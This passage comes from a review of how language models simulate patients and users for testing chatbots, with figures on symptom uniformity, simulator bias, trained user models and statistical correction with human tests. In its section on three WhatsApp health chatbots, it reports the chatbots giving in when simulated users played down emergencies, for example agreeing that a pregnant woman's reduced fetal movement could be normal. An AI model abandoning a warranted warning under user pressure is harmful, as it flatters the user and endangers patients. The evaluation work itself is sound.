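The researchers also told the models to fake an injury for the discount. Fifteen of the 17 models had higher totals and a larger share of "extremely" answers when faking than when playing a genuinely injured student. Among the human students, those who faked did not score higher than the injured ones.

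This is encouraging for studies that use lay role-players, such as the Oxford trial. The students had no injury to describe, yet they produced a realistic mix of present and absent symptoms, so lack of illness can't fully explain why simulated patients are so uniform. But the evidence comes from one small group of students filling in a form. They also chose which injury to fake, while role-players working from a written scenario have less freedom.

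### Longer prompts, larger models and reasoning

The researchers tried several ways of making seven of the models more varied. This table gives the median result for each. The last column shows how often the total fell in the requested severity band.

| What the model received | Diversity, as a share of people's | Totals in the requested band |
|---|---|---|
| A one-line persona with a severity label | 16% | 39% |
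| The same, with a reminder that people differ | 29% | 48% |
| The same, with a short biography | 23% | 47% |
| A target total and no label | 35% | 68% |
| Five real answer sheets from the target band | 48% | 83% |
| TalkDep personas | 41% | Not applicable |
| CACTUS intake forms | 39% | Not applicable |

The biography had little effect, probably because it gave a name, age, occupation and source of stress but no symptoms. The five real answer sheets worked best because they showed the model which symptoms can be absent. Even so, diversity stayed below half the human level.

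Professionally written personas didn't close the gap. *TalkDep* (2025) provides 12 personas of 300 to 580 words, which its developers wrote with three clinical psychologists. Each describes four key symptoms along with the person's history and way of speaking. The models usually reported those four symptoms, but at moderate severity and above they also reported most of the others. If a persona doesn't say whether the patient has an appetite problem, for example, the model usually adds one.

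Larger models did not reliably produce more varied patients. At PHQ-9 totals of 15–24, diversity fell from 2.32 points for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.88 for the full GPT-4.1, but rose from 1.95 for GPT-4o mini to 2.43 for GPT-4o. Diversity among real people was 7.35. None of the models came from OpenAI's newer GPT-6 family, so the exact figures may not hold for the best current simulators.

Letting a model reason before it answered produced a more misleading improvement, because its total scores matched the request more often but its symptom patterns remained unrealistic. GPT-5 mini scored in the requested band 52% of the time with reasoning at its minimum and 99% of the time at the highest setting. But among totals of 15–24, it still reported all nine symptoms in 91% of responses, while only 20.5% of people in that range did.

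### The effect on an assessment agent

Because answering a questionnaire is very different from having a conversation, the researchers also interviewed the simulated patients. The interviews followed a fixed script covering each PHQ-9 symptom in turn, and a language model then rated the symptoms from the transcript. Together, the script and the rater formed an *assessment agent*, a system for assessing how ill a patient is. The researchers scored it as a developer would, by checking its ratings against the instructions given to each simulated patient.

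Some simulated patients received only a severity label. Others received a real person's answers from the US survey as private background, with instructions never to recite them as a list. The agent placed 42–61% of the patients with survey answers in the correct severity band, depending on the model playing the patient, compared with 20–26% of those with only a label.

The agent's low score mainly reflects a mismatch between the patients and the answer key. The agent itself did not get worse between the two tests. It rated almost every patient labelled mild, moderate or moderately severe above the labelled band, because those patients described more illness than their label implied. Only its ratings of patients labelled severe, a quarter of the interviews, were likely to count as correct.

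Uniform patients also made part of the test too easy. Patients with real profiles lacked an average of 18.8% of the eight symptoms other than self-harm. With these patients, the agent correctly judged whether a symptom was present 96–98% of the time, while an agent that ignored the answers and declared every symptom present would have scored 81%. Patients with only a label seemed to have nearly every symptom, so both agents would have scored close to 100%, and a developer could not have told them apart.

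Such a failure could have serious consequences when an adviser asks about suicide. Among people with PHQ-9 totals of 15–24, 43% reported thoughts of death or self-harm, compared with 60–100% of the simulated patients, depending on the model. The researchers trained a simple screening program on the simulated answers to predict who would report such thoughts. For people who scored 15–19 on the other eight questions, it predicted that 73% would, but only 38.5% did.

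Five graduate students without clinical training checked the interview results by rating 64 transcripts. On average, they placed 56% of the patients with real profiles in the correct band and 35% of those with only a label. The model rater placed 48% and 33% of the same patients correctly, so the difference between the two groups is not due only to the model rater.

The researchers built the agent themselves, and its script didn't change in response to answers. An adviser that asked follow-up questions might separate occasional symptoms from constant ones more accurately. The researchers also used the TalkDep and CACTUS descriptions without the software that normally guides those simulators' conversations. The result shows how uniform patients can distort a score, but the distortion could be much larger or smaller with another adviser.

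### Building patients from real symptom profiles

In *The Average Patient*, the most effective way to make simulated patients vary more was to give each one a real person's symptom profile. When patients had only a severity label, two interviews differed by 0.36 to 1.01 points on average. With real profiles, they differed by 3.30 to 4.91 points, half to two thirds of the variation in the profiles themselves.

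Some variation between patients disappeared because the models exaggerated mild symptoms. When a profile gave a symptom as present on "several days", the student raters judged it more frequent 75% of the time. The model rater also marked about 15% of absent symptoms as present, perhaps because the simulated patients mentioned a little tiredness or worry where the real person had reported none.

Developers who can't use real records can generate profiles with a statistical model fitted to survey answers. These profiles restored about as much variation as real records did. However, the model treats symptoms as unrelated once it has accounted for overall severity, so it loses some of the real links between them, such as the one between poor sleep and tiredness.

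A symptom profile also leaves out much of what makes one patient different from another, including whether they would mention a symptom without being asked and what they would call it. The script asked about every symptom directly, so these interviews can't show whether patients with real profiles disclose information more realistically. *Developing Virtual Personas from User-Level Social Media Data* (2026) builds personas from richer material, the anonymised posts of Italian Reddit users who reported depression or anxiety. Such posts could supply people's own wording and priorities, though only for those who write about their distress online.

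### Simulated populations and national figures

In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) tested prompts that don't specify a severity. Four inexpensive models each responded 60 times to each of 120 demographic profiles, which combined race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Half of the 60 responses were to the profile written as a clinician's notes, and half were to the profile written as a self-description. Keough compared the resulting 28,800 responses with US survey data on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about self-harm.

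Individually, the cases looked sound. A diagnosis of depression requires low mood or loss of interest, and 97.3% of the simulated patients with a total score of 10 or more had at least one of these on more than half the days. That is better than chance, but no clinicians reviewed the cases.

As a population, the simulated patients were far more ill than real adults. Their average score was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group with a reliable comparison figure. Of the simulated patients, 18.2% scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of adults. These comparisons leave out the transgender profiles, for which no national figures exist.

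None of the 14,400 simulated responses scored 20 or more, the most severe range. About one adult in 170 scores that high, so about 85 of the responses should have. More than half of the simulated patients scored between 5 and 9, compared with 15.4% of adults.

Some of this bunching may come from the prompt, which asked for the symptoms statistically likely for each profile. Keough therefore makes no claim about how much individual patients should vary. Average scores are a fairer comparison, though the result depends on which survey is used. The smallest error fell from 2.75 to 1.83 points when the comparison used the most recent survey, from 2021–2023.

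A developer can add the missing severe cases by asking for them in the prompt, as *The Average Patient* did. The developer then controls how many patients are severely ill, but those patients will still tend to share the same symptoms.

Differences between groups can disappear too. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average. The simulated Black patients scored 0.13 points lower than the simulated White patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone using these patients to check for racial disparities would miss the real difference. Similarly, tests with simulated shoppers didn't show that the adviser was less successful with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

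### The same problem among users of coding and writing tools

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users who had asked a chatbot for help with code or writing. A language model described how each user made requests, gave background, responded and wrote. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour and compared how many real and simulated users fell into each.

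A simulator can miss behaviour that is common among real users or produce behaviour that is rare among them. This method separates the two errors, which an average would combine. For coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro made both. It seldom reproduced terse, businesslike messages and blunt commands, and it added too many greetings and thanks.

Two groups of real users with similar coding goals differed by 0.028 on a scale where 0 means an identical mix of behaviour. The best simulator, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. The gaps were larger for writing. People seeking medical or legal advice may behave differently from people who want help with coding or writing, so these figures can't be applied directly to advisers.

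Simulators also tend to resemble one another, so replacing one with another may add little variety. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports this tendency among 37 language models answering a Lithuanian workplace psychology survey. A simple statistical model that didn't use a language model reproduced the spread of people's answers, and the links between those answers, better than any of the 37.

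Mixing simulators helped only when they behaved differently. When Mehri and colleagues picked Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 at random for each coding conversation, the gap fell from 0.246 to 0.226. That is still about eight times the difference between the two groups of real users.

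## Correcting simulators and combining them with human tests

Mixing simulators leaves most of the gap between simulated and real people, so developers have also tried to improve individual simulated patients. Basing patients on real symptom profiles makes them more varied, and newer models that simulate resistance give in less easily. Other changes make patients disclose information more slowly, describe symptoms less clearly or speak less politely, or retrain the model on messages from real users. Researchers have tested only some of these changes by comparing the simulators with real people.

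### Slower and vaguer patients

The most direct remedy for oversharing is to limit how much a simulated patient can say at once. In *The Dialogue That Heals*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) split each patient's record into small separate facts, called *atomic information units*, with an average of about 24 per case. At each turn, the simulator picks at most three facts relevant to the doctor's question and answers from those. Two further changes make the wording vaguer and more colloquial, and add poor recall, misunderstandings and emotion.

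Gong and colleagues added the changes one at a time, with GPT-4o mini as the doctor:

| Simulated patient | Coverage of relevant facts (0 to 1) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.513 | 57.6% |
| At most three facts per turn | 0.438 | 56.8% |
| The same, with vaguer wording | 0.397 | 52.0% |
| The same, with poor recall and emotion | 0.395 | 51.4% |

The limit of three facts per round noticeably reduced coverage but hardly affected accuracy, probably in part because it delays facts without removing them. Ten rounds allow 30 facts, more than the average case contains. The limit also doesn't make simulated patients misjudge what matters, as the Oxford participant with gallstones did.

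Vaguer wording cost another 4.8 points of accuracy, probably because a vague description takes information away.

All the patients in this experiment were simulated, and the human annotators checked the scoring. The results therefore show that the changes make the test harder, but not whether they make the patients more like real ones.

In *Think Like a Doctor*, three physicians compared pairs of replies in 41 dialogues, one from the paper's vaguer simulated patient and one from the original PatientSim, without knowing which was which. They preferred the vaguer reply in 46.3% of cases and the original in 24.4%, and rated the two as comparable in the other 29.3%.

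The preference was modest, and the test was narrow because only the patient's last reply differed. The original simulator had written everything the patient said earlier. The physicians barely agreed with one another overall, although agreement rose to 0.48 on cases where they made a definite judgment within their area of confidence. They also know how patients talk in a clinic, but people may type differently to a chatbot. Two physicians who read ten whole dialogues found the vagueness plausible but noticed that some patients disclosed a symptom abruptly and late.

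### Less politeness, and training on real users

Seshadri and colleagues did check a correction against human results. They told their simulated shoppers to use expressions such as "please" and "thank you" no more than once or twice in a conversation. They then recalculated the calibration error using the same human results as before.

| Human comparison group | Original error (points) | Error with less polite shoppers (points) |
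|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 11.7 | 14.1 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| India | 18.9 | 12.7 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 11.4 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 18.6 |

The error fell for three groups and rose for two. More realistic politeness probably doesn't explain this difference. The two American groups used polite expressions in 19.1% and 19.7% of their messages, so a less polite simulator should have come closer to both.

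A simpler explanation is that the instruction lowered the adviser's success rate with simulated shoppers from 50.0% to 46.7%. This brought the rate closer to those for the groups the adviser served worst and further from the 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English. The Nigerian result doesn't fit this explanation, though with only 18 tasks some of the changes may be noise. Either way, a developer who tested the new prompt on only one group could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

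Prompting can only partly make a model trained to be a helpful assistant write like a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead started from a model without that training and taught it to write the user's side of 343,951 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted. The model, UserLM-8B, then learned to produce the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to recognise when the user would end the conversation.

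Naous and colleagues compared its messages with human ones:

| Measure | People | UserLM-8B | GPT-4o playing a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 94.0% | 94.6% | 74.4% |
| Words copied from the summary of the user's aim | 1.7% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| AI detector's average confidence that a person wrote the message | 90.2% | 80.2% | 3.3% |

On these measures, UserLM-8B was far closer to people. It also scored 63.5 out of 100 at ending conversations where the real user had, compared with 1.4 for GPT-4o. However, these people were general chatbot users, and few were asking for medical or legal advice.

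The effect on an assistant's score is harder to interpret. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% as the assistant when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8B played the user. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, but no people attempted the tasks for comparison.

UserLM-8B also added demands that weren't part of the task, such as a name for the function the assistant had to write, more often than GPT-4o (43.8% against 1.1%). An assistant that met an added demand could fail the original test, so some of the 17-point drop may be due to the simulator. UserLM-8B's advantage in open conversation didn't carry over to customer service, where it scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, compared with 76.0 for the best prompted simulator.

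### When the trained assistant meets people

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, so another way to judge a simulator is to test whether people prefer the assistant trained with it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages.

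The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants and chose the better one.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the prompted simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
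| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the prompted one | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training the assistant with the prompted simulator had no detectable benefit for people, even though it raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when that simulator played the user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 in the same test, so the prompted simulator couldn't distinguish the two assistants, although people could.

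With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, the two assistants scored 72.9 and 82.5. The gap was similar (73.0 and 82.8) with a second fine-tuned simulator that wasn't used to train either assistant. Suh and colleagues therefore suggest testing assistants with simulators they weren't trained on, as a cheap substitute for some human tests. This seems sensible for developers of advisers too, provided that at least one of the simulators was trained on data from real users.

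Better prompts for the simulator improved the assistant trained with it, but fine-tuning the simulator helped more. On a benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant met 51.1% of the requirements before training. Training with the plain prompted simulator raised this to 53.6%, and adding real opening messages and varied personas raised it to 57.7%. Training with a fine-tuned simulator raised it to 61.5%. Using a larger model as the simulator raised the score with fine-tuning to 64.8%, but brought no reliable gain when the simulator was only prompted.

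These results concern help with writing, where people judge replies by preference. The assistant showed no significant gain on mathematics or programming, where answers are right or wrong. A patient may prefer a reassuring reply to a correct one, so the 58% isn't evidence that fine-tuned simulators would produce safer medical advice.

Assistants can learn useful habits from imperfect simulators. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that what an assistant learned from simulated users carried over to people. In the human test, participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, possibly because they stopped once they felt they had said enough. The simulator's simple rule for impatience did not include this behaviour, and the researchers suggest adding it to future versions.

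### Three health chatbots on WhatsApp

Simulation is most convincing as a way to find dangerous advice before patients receive it. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three WhatsApp chatbots. One advises teachers and parents in South Africa about children's hearing, another coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and the third screens people in India for a breathing-exercise programme. They ran on general models from OpenAI or Anthropic, or on Google's medical model MedGemma.

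Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated the users. One persona was a Kenyan woman who mixes Swahili and English and can't afford the brown rice and oats that the chatbot keeps recommending. Local staff compared the personas with samples of earlier conversations and asked for changes until they judged the personas representative. This check used expert judgment based on real data, but Mittal and colleagues did not give real people and simulated users the same test.

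Across more than 5,000 turns, the main failure was that the chatbots recognised an emergency but backed down when the user minimised it. One simulated user, 32 weeks pregnant, reported that her baby was moving less. The Kenyan chatbot correctly treated this as urgent. But when she mentioned a few small movements and suggested that babies sleep a lot, it agreed that this could be normal. At first, the Kenyan chatbot maintained its advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After the team revised it, both versions did so in all nine.

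Some of the faults were in the software around the model. A "thanks" from the user could close a session while an emergency was unresolved. In one conversation, a user's message about voices telling her to harm her baby went to the main menu because the previous step had ended the session. Changing the prompt did not fix these faults, and a test of the model alone would have missed them.

The Indian chatbot had to decide who could safely join the exercise programme. In the first round, 4 of the 18 simulated users it accepted should have been refused or referred to a clinician. In the second round, all 14 it accepted were suitable. Overall accuracy rose from 86% to 92%.

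The before-and-after scores are less reliable than the individual failures. The team increased the number of scenarios between rounds, from 15 to 55 in Kenya and from 19 to 37 in South Africa, so later scores cover different tests. In the first three Kenyan rounds, the chatbot retained details from earlier scenarios and addressed a farmer as a new mother. The team included the simulator's maker and people from the organisations running the chatbots, who all had an interest in a good result.

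One of the repairs also looks incomplete. When a simulated parent described signs of meningitis, the revised South African chatbot refused seven times to say that waiting until morning was safe, but it never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy soon.

Mittal and colleagues fixed the failures before releasing the revised safety measures or, where a chatbot was already in use, before expanding it. They still consider live monitoring necessary because their personas and scenarios are limited, and real users vary more in language and literacy and have longer conversations. They also want developers to repeat the checks whenever the underlying model changes.

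Satisfaction ratings would be a poor way to monitor chatbots, because a user who has just persuaded a chatbot to call her bleeding harmless will probably find the reply helpful. Someone therefore has to review the conversations, especially those in which the chatbot withdrew a warning.

### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

A tester can show that a chatbot can fail with a single case, as long as a patient might plausibly write the message and clinicians agree that the answer is dangerous. The case of the pregnant user meets both conditions. It doesn't matter that her instructions were to play down her symptoms, because some real patients will do the same.

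A failure rate, like a sycophancy score, also depends on how many users behave this way. The Kenyan chatbot initially backed down in seven of nine scenarios, but only data on real users can show how many people play down an emergency.

Even the 78% is uncertain, because the team chose the nine scenarios to be difficult. Good results are uncertain too. The revised Indian chatbot had no errors among the 14 users it accepted, but even if they had been a random sample of real users, the true error rate could have been as high as about 19%, at the 95% confidence level.

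A simulated test that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety if the simulator rarely behaves in the ways that cause failures. Cooperative simulated patients would never have revealed that the Kenyan chatbot backs down. Naous and colleagues similarly recommend using simulation to find flaws that affect many people, and working with specific groups of users to learn how those groups behave.

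### Correcting a large simulated test with a small human one

Developers who need a rate can combine the two kinds of test. They run every scenario with simulated patients, repeat a random selection with people, and use the difference to correct the simulated average:

Estimate = simulated mean over all scenarios + mean of (human result − simulated result) over the scenarios also tested with people

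This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name. The method combines a few real measurements with many machine predictions, without assuming that the predictions are accurate. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the same formula for simulated survey respondents.

In this invented example, the numbers resemble Oxford's. Simulated patients identify their condition in 61% of attempts across 200 scenarios. The developer picks 20 of the scenarios at random and tests them with people, who succeed 32% of the time. Simulated patients succeeded 58% of the time on the same 20, so the mean difference is −26 points:

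61% + (−26 points) = 35%

The human results alone would have given 32%. The corrected estimate is higher because the 20 scenarios happened to be slightly harder than average for simulated patients, and the formula adjusts for this.

The correction removes the simulator's average error, but it can make the estimate more or less precise. That depends on three quantities. σ_human and σ_sim are the standard deviations of the human and simulated success rates, which measure how much those rates vary from one scenario to another. The correlation, ρ, is high if the scenarios that are hard for simulated patients are also hard for people. With *n* scenarios tested on people and a very large number simulated, the variances of the two estimates are:

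Human sample alone: σ_human² / *n*

Corrected estimate: (σ_human² + σ_sim² − 2ρ × σ_human × σ_sim) / *n*

The second is smaller only if σ_sim² is less than 2ρ × σ_human × σ_sim. Dividing both sides by 2 × σ_human × σ_sim gives the condition:

ρ > σ_sim / (2σ_human)

If human and simulated results vary equally, the correlation between them has to exceed 0.5 for the simulation to help. If the simulated results vary twice as much, the correlation would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the developer would do better to ignore the simulation.

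Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, reduce this risk by giving the simulated results a weight, λ:

Estimate = λ × simulated mean over all scenarios + mean of (human result − λ × simulated result) over the scenarios also tested with people

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 leaves only the human results. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased at any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased. The best weight is larger when the correlation is higher.

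The next table continues the example, assuming that both kinds of success rate have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. It gives the estimate's standard error, which is the typical size of its random error, in percentage points.

| Correlation between human and simulated results | 20 human scenarios alone | Corrected with 200 simulated scenarios | Corrected with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
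| 0.2 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| 0.8 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the original formula gives an estimate about as precise as testing 43 scenarios with people. At 0.2, the estimate is less precise than it would be without the simulation, and even the best weight improves precision by almost nothing.

The last column is optimistic because a developer has to estimate the best weight from the same few human results. For one version of the weighted method, *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that the method helps only when the correlation is at least 1 / √(*n*/2 − 2), where *n* is the number of human scenarios. That minimum is about 0.35 with 20 scenarios and about 0.14 with 100.

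The Oxford simulator might not have met this condition, since its results did not predict where the chatbots would fail with people. The corrected average would still have been unbiased, but the simulated conversations might have added little or no precision. A developer can check this by calculating the correlation on scenarios tested with both simulated users and people, though an estimate from 20 scenarios is rough. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) also treats simulation as a way to reduce the number of human participants, and the size of the reduction depends on how well the predictions match the real results.

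The formula also assumes that the scenarios tested with people are a fair sample of the whole set. If a developer leaves out emergencies because they are distressing to act, the correction will apply only to the milder cases. If the participants are role-players, the estimate will describe role-players, no matter how many simulated patients are added.

The −26 points apply only to one adviser and one simulator, so the developer would need new human results after changing either. A correction for the average user may also be wrong for a particular group, such as the speakers of African American Vernacular English in the shopping tasks.

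### What a study should report

*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) proposes reporting every simulated estimate with its comparison design and unit of analysis. The unit matters because 200 scenarios run 50 times each are still 200 cases.

Readers of a study that uses simulated patients or clients need at least the following details:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Comparator | Whether the people were ill, lay role-players, students or standardised patients, how the researchers recruited them, and whom they excluded |
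| Prompt | The full instructions and a sample case, including whether the simulator receives the diagnosis |
| Disclosure rule | What the patient volunteers, what it withholds until asked, how much it can say per turn, and when it can leave |
| Simulator models | Results for each of several models, including exact versions, instead of only an average or the most favourable result |
| Human check | The same adviser's score with people on the same scenarios, the difference for each scenario, and results for important groups |

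Seshadri and colleagues also ask for several simulator models and a check against a varied group of people. Researchers who run no human check can still report the failures they found, but they should say that any percentage applies to simulated patients.

In the invented example, the headline figure would be 35%, the result for lay role-players. With a correlation of 0.8 and the original formula, its 95% confidence interval would be about 26% to 44%. The 61% for simulated patients would appear beside the 35%, with the name of the model that played them.
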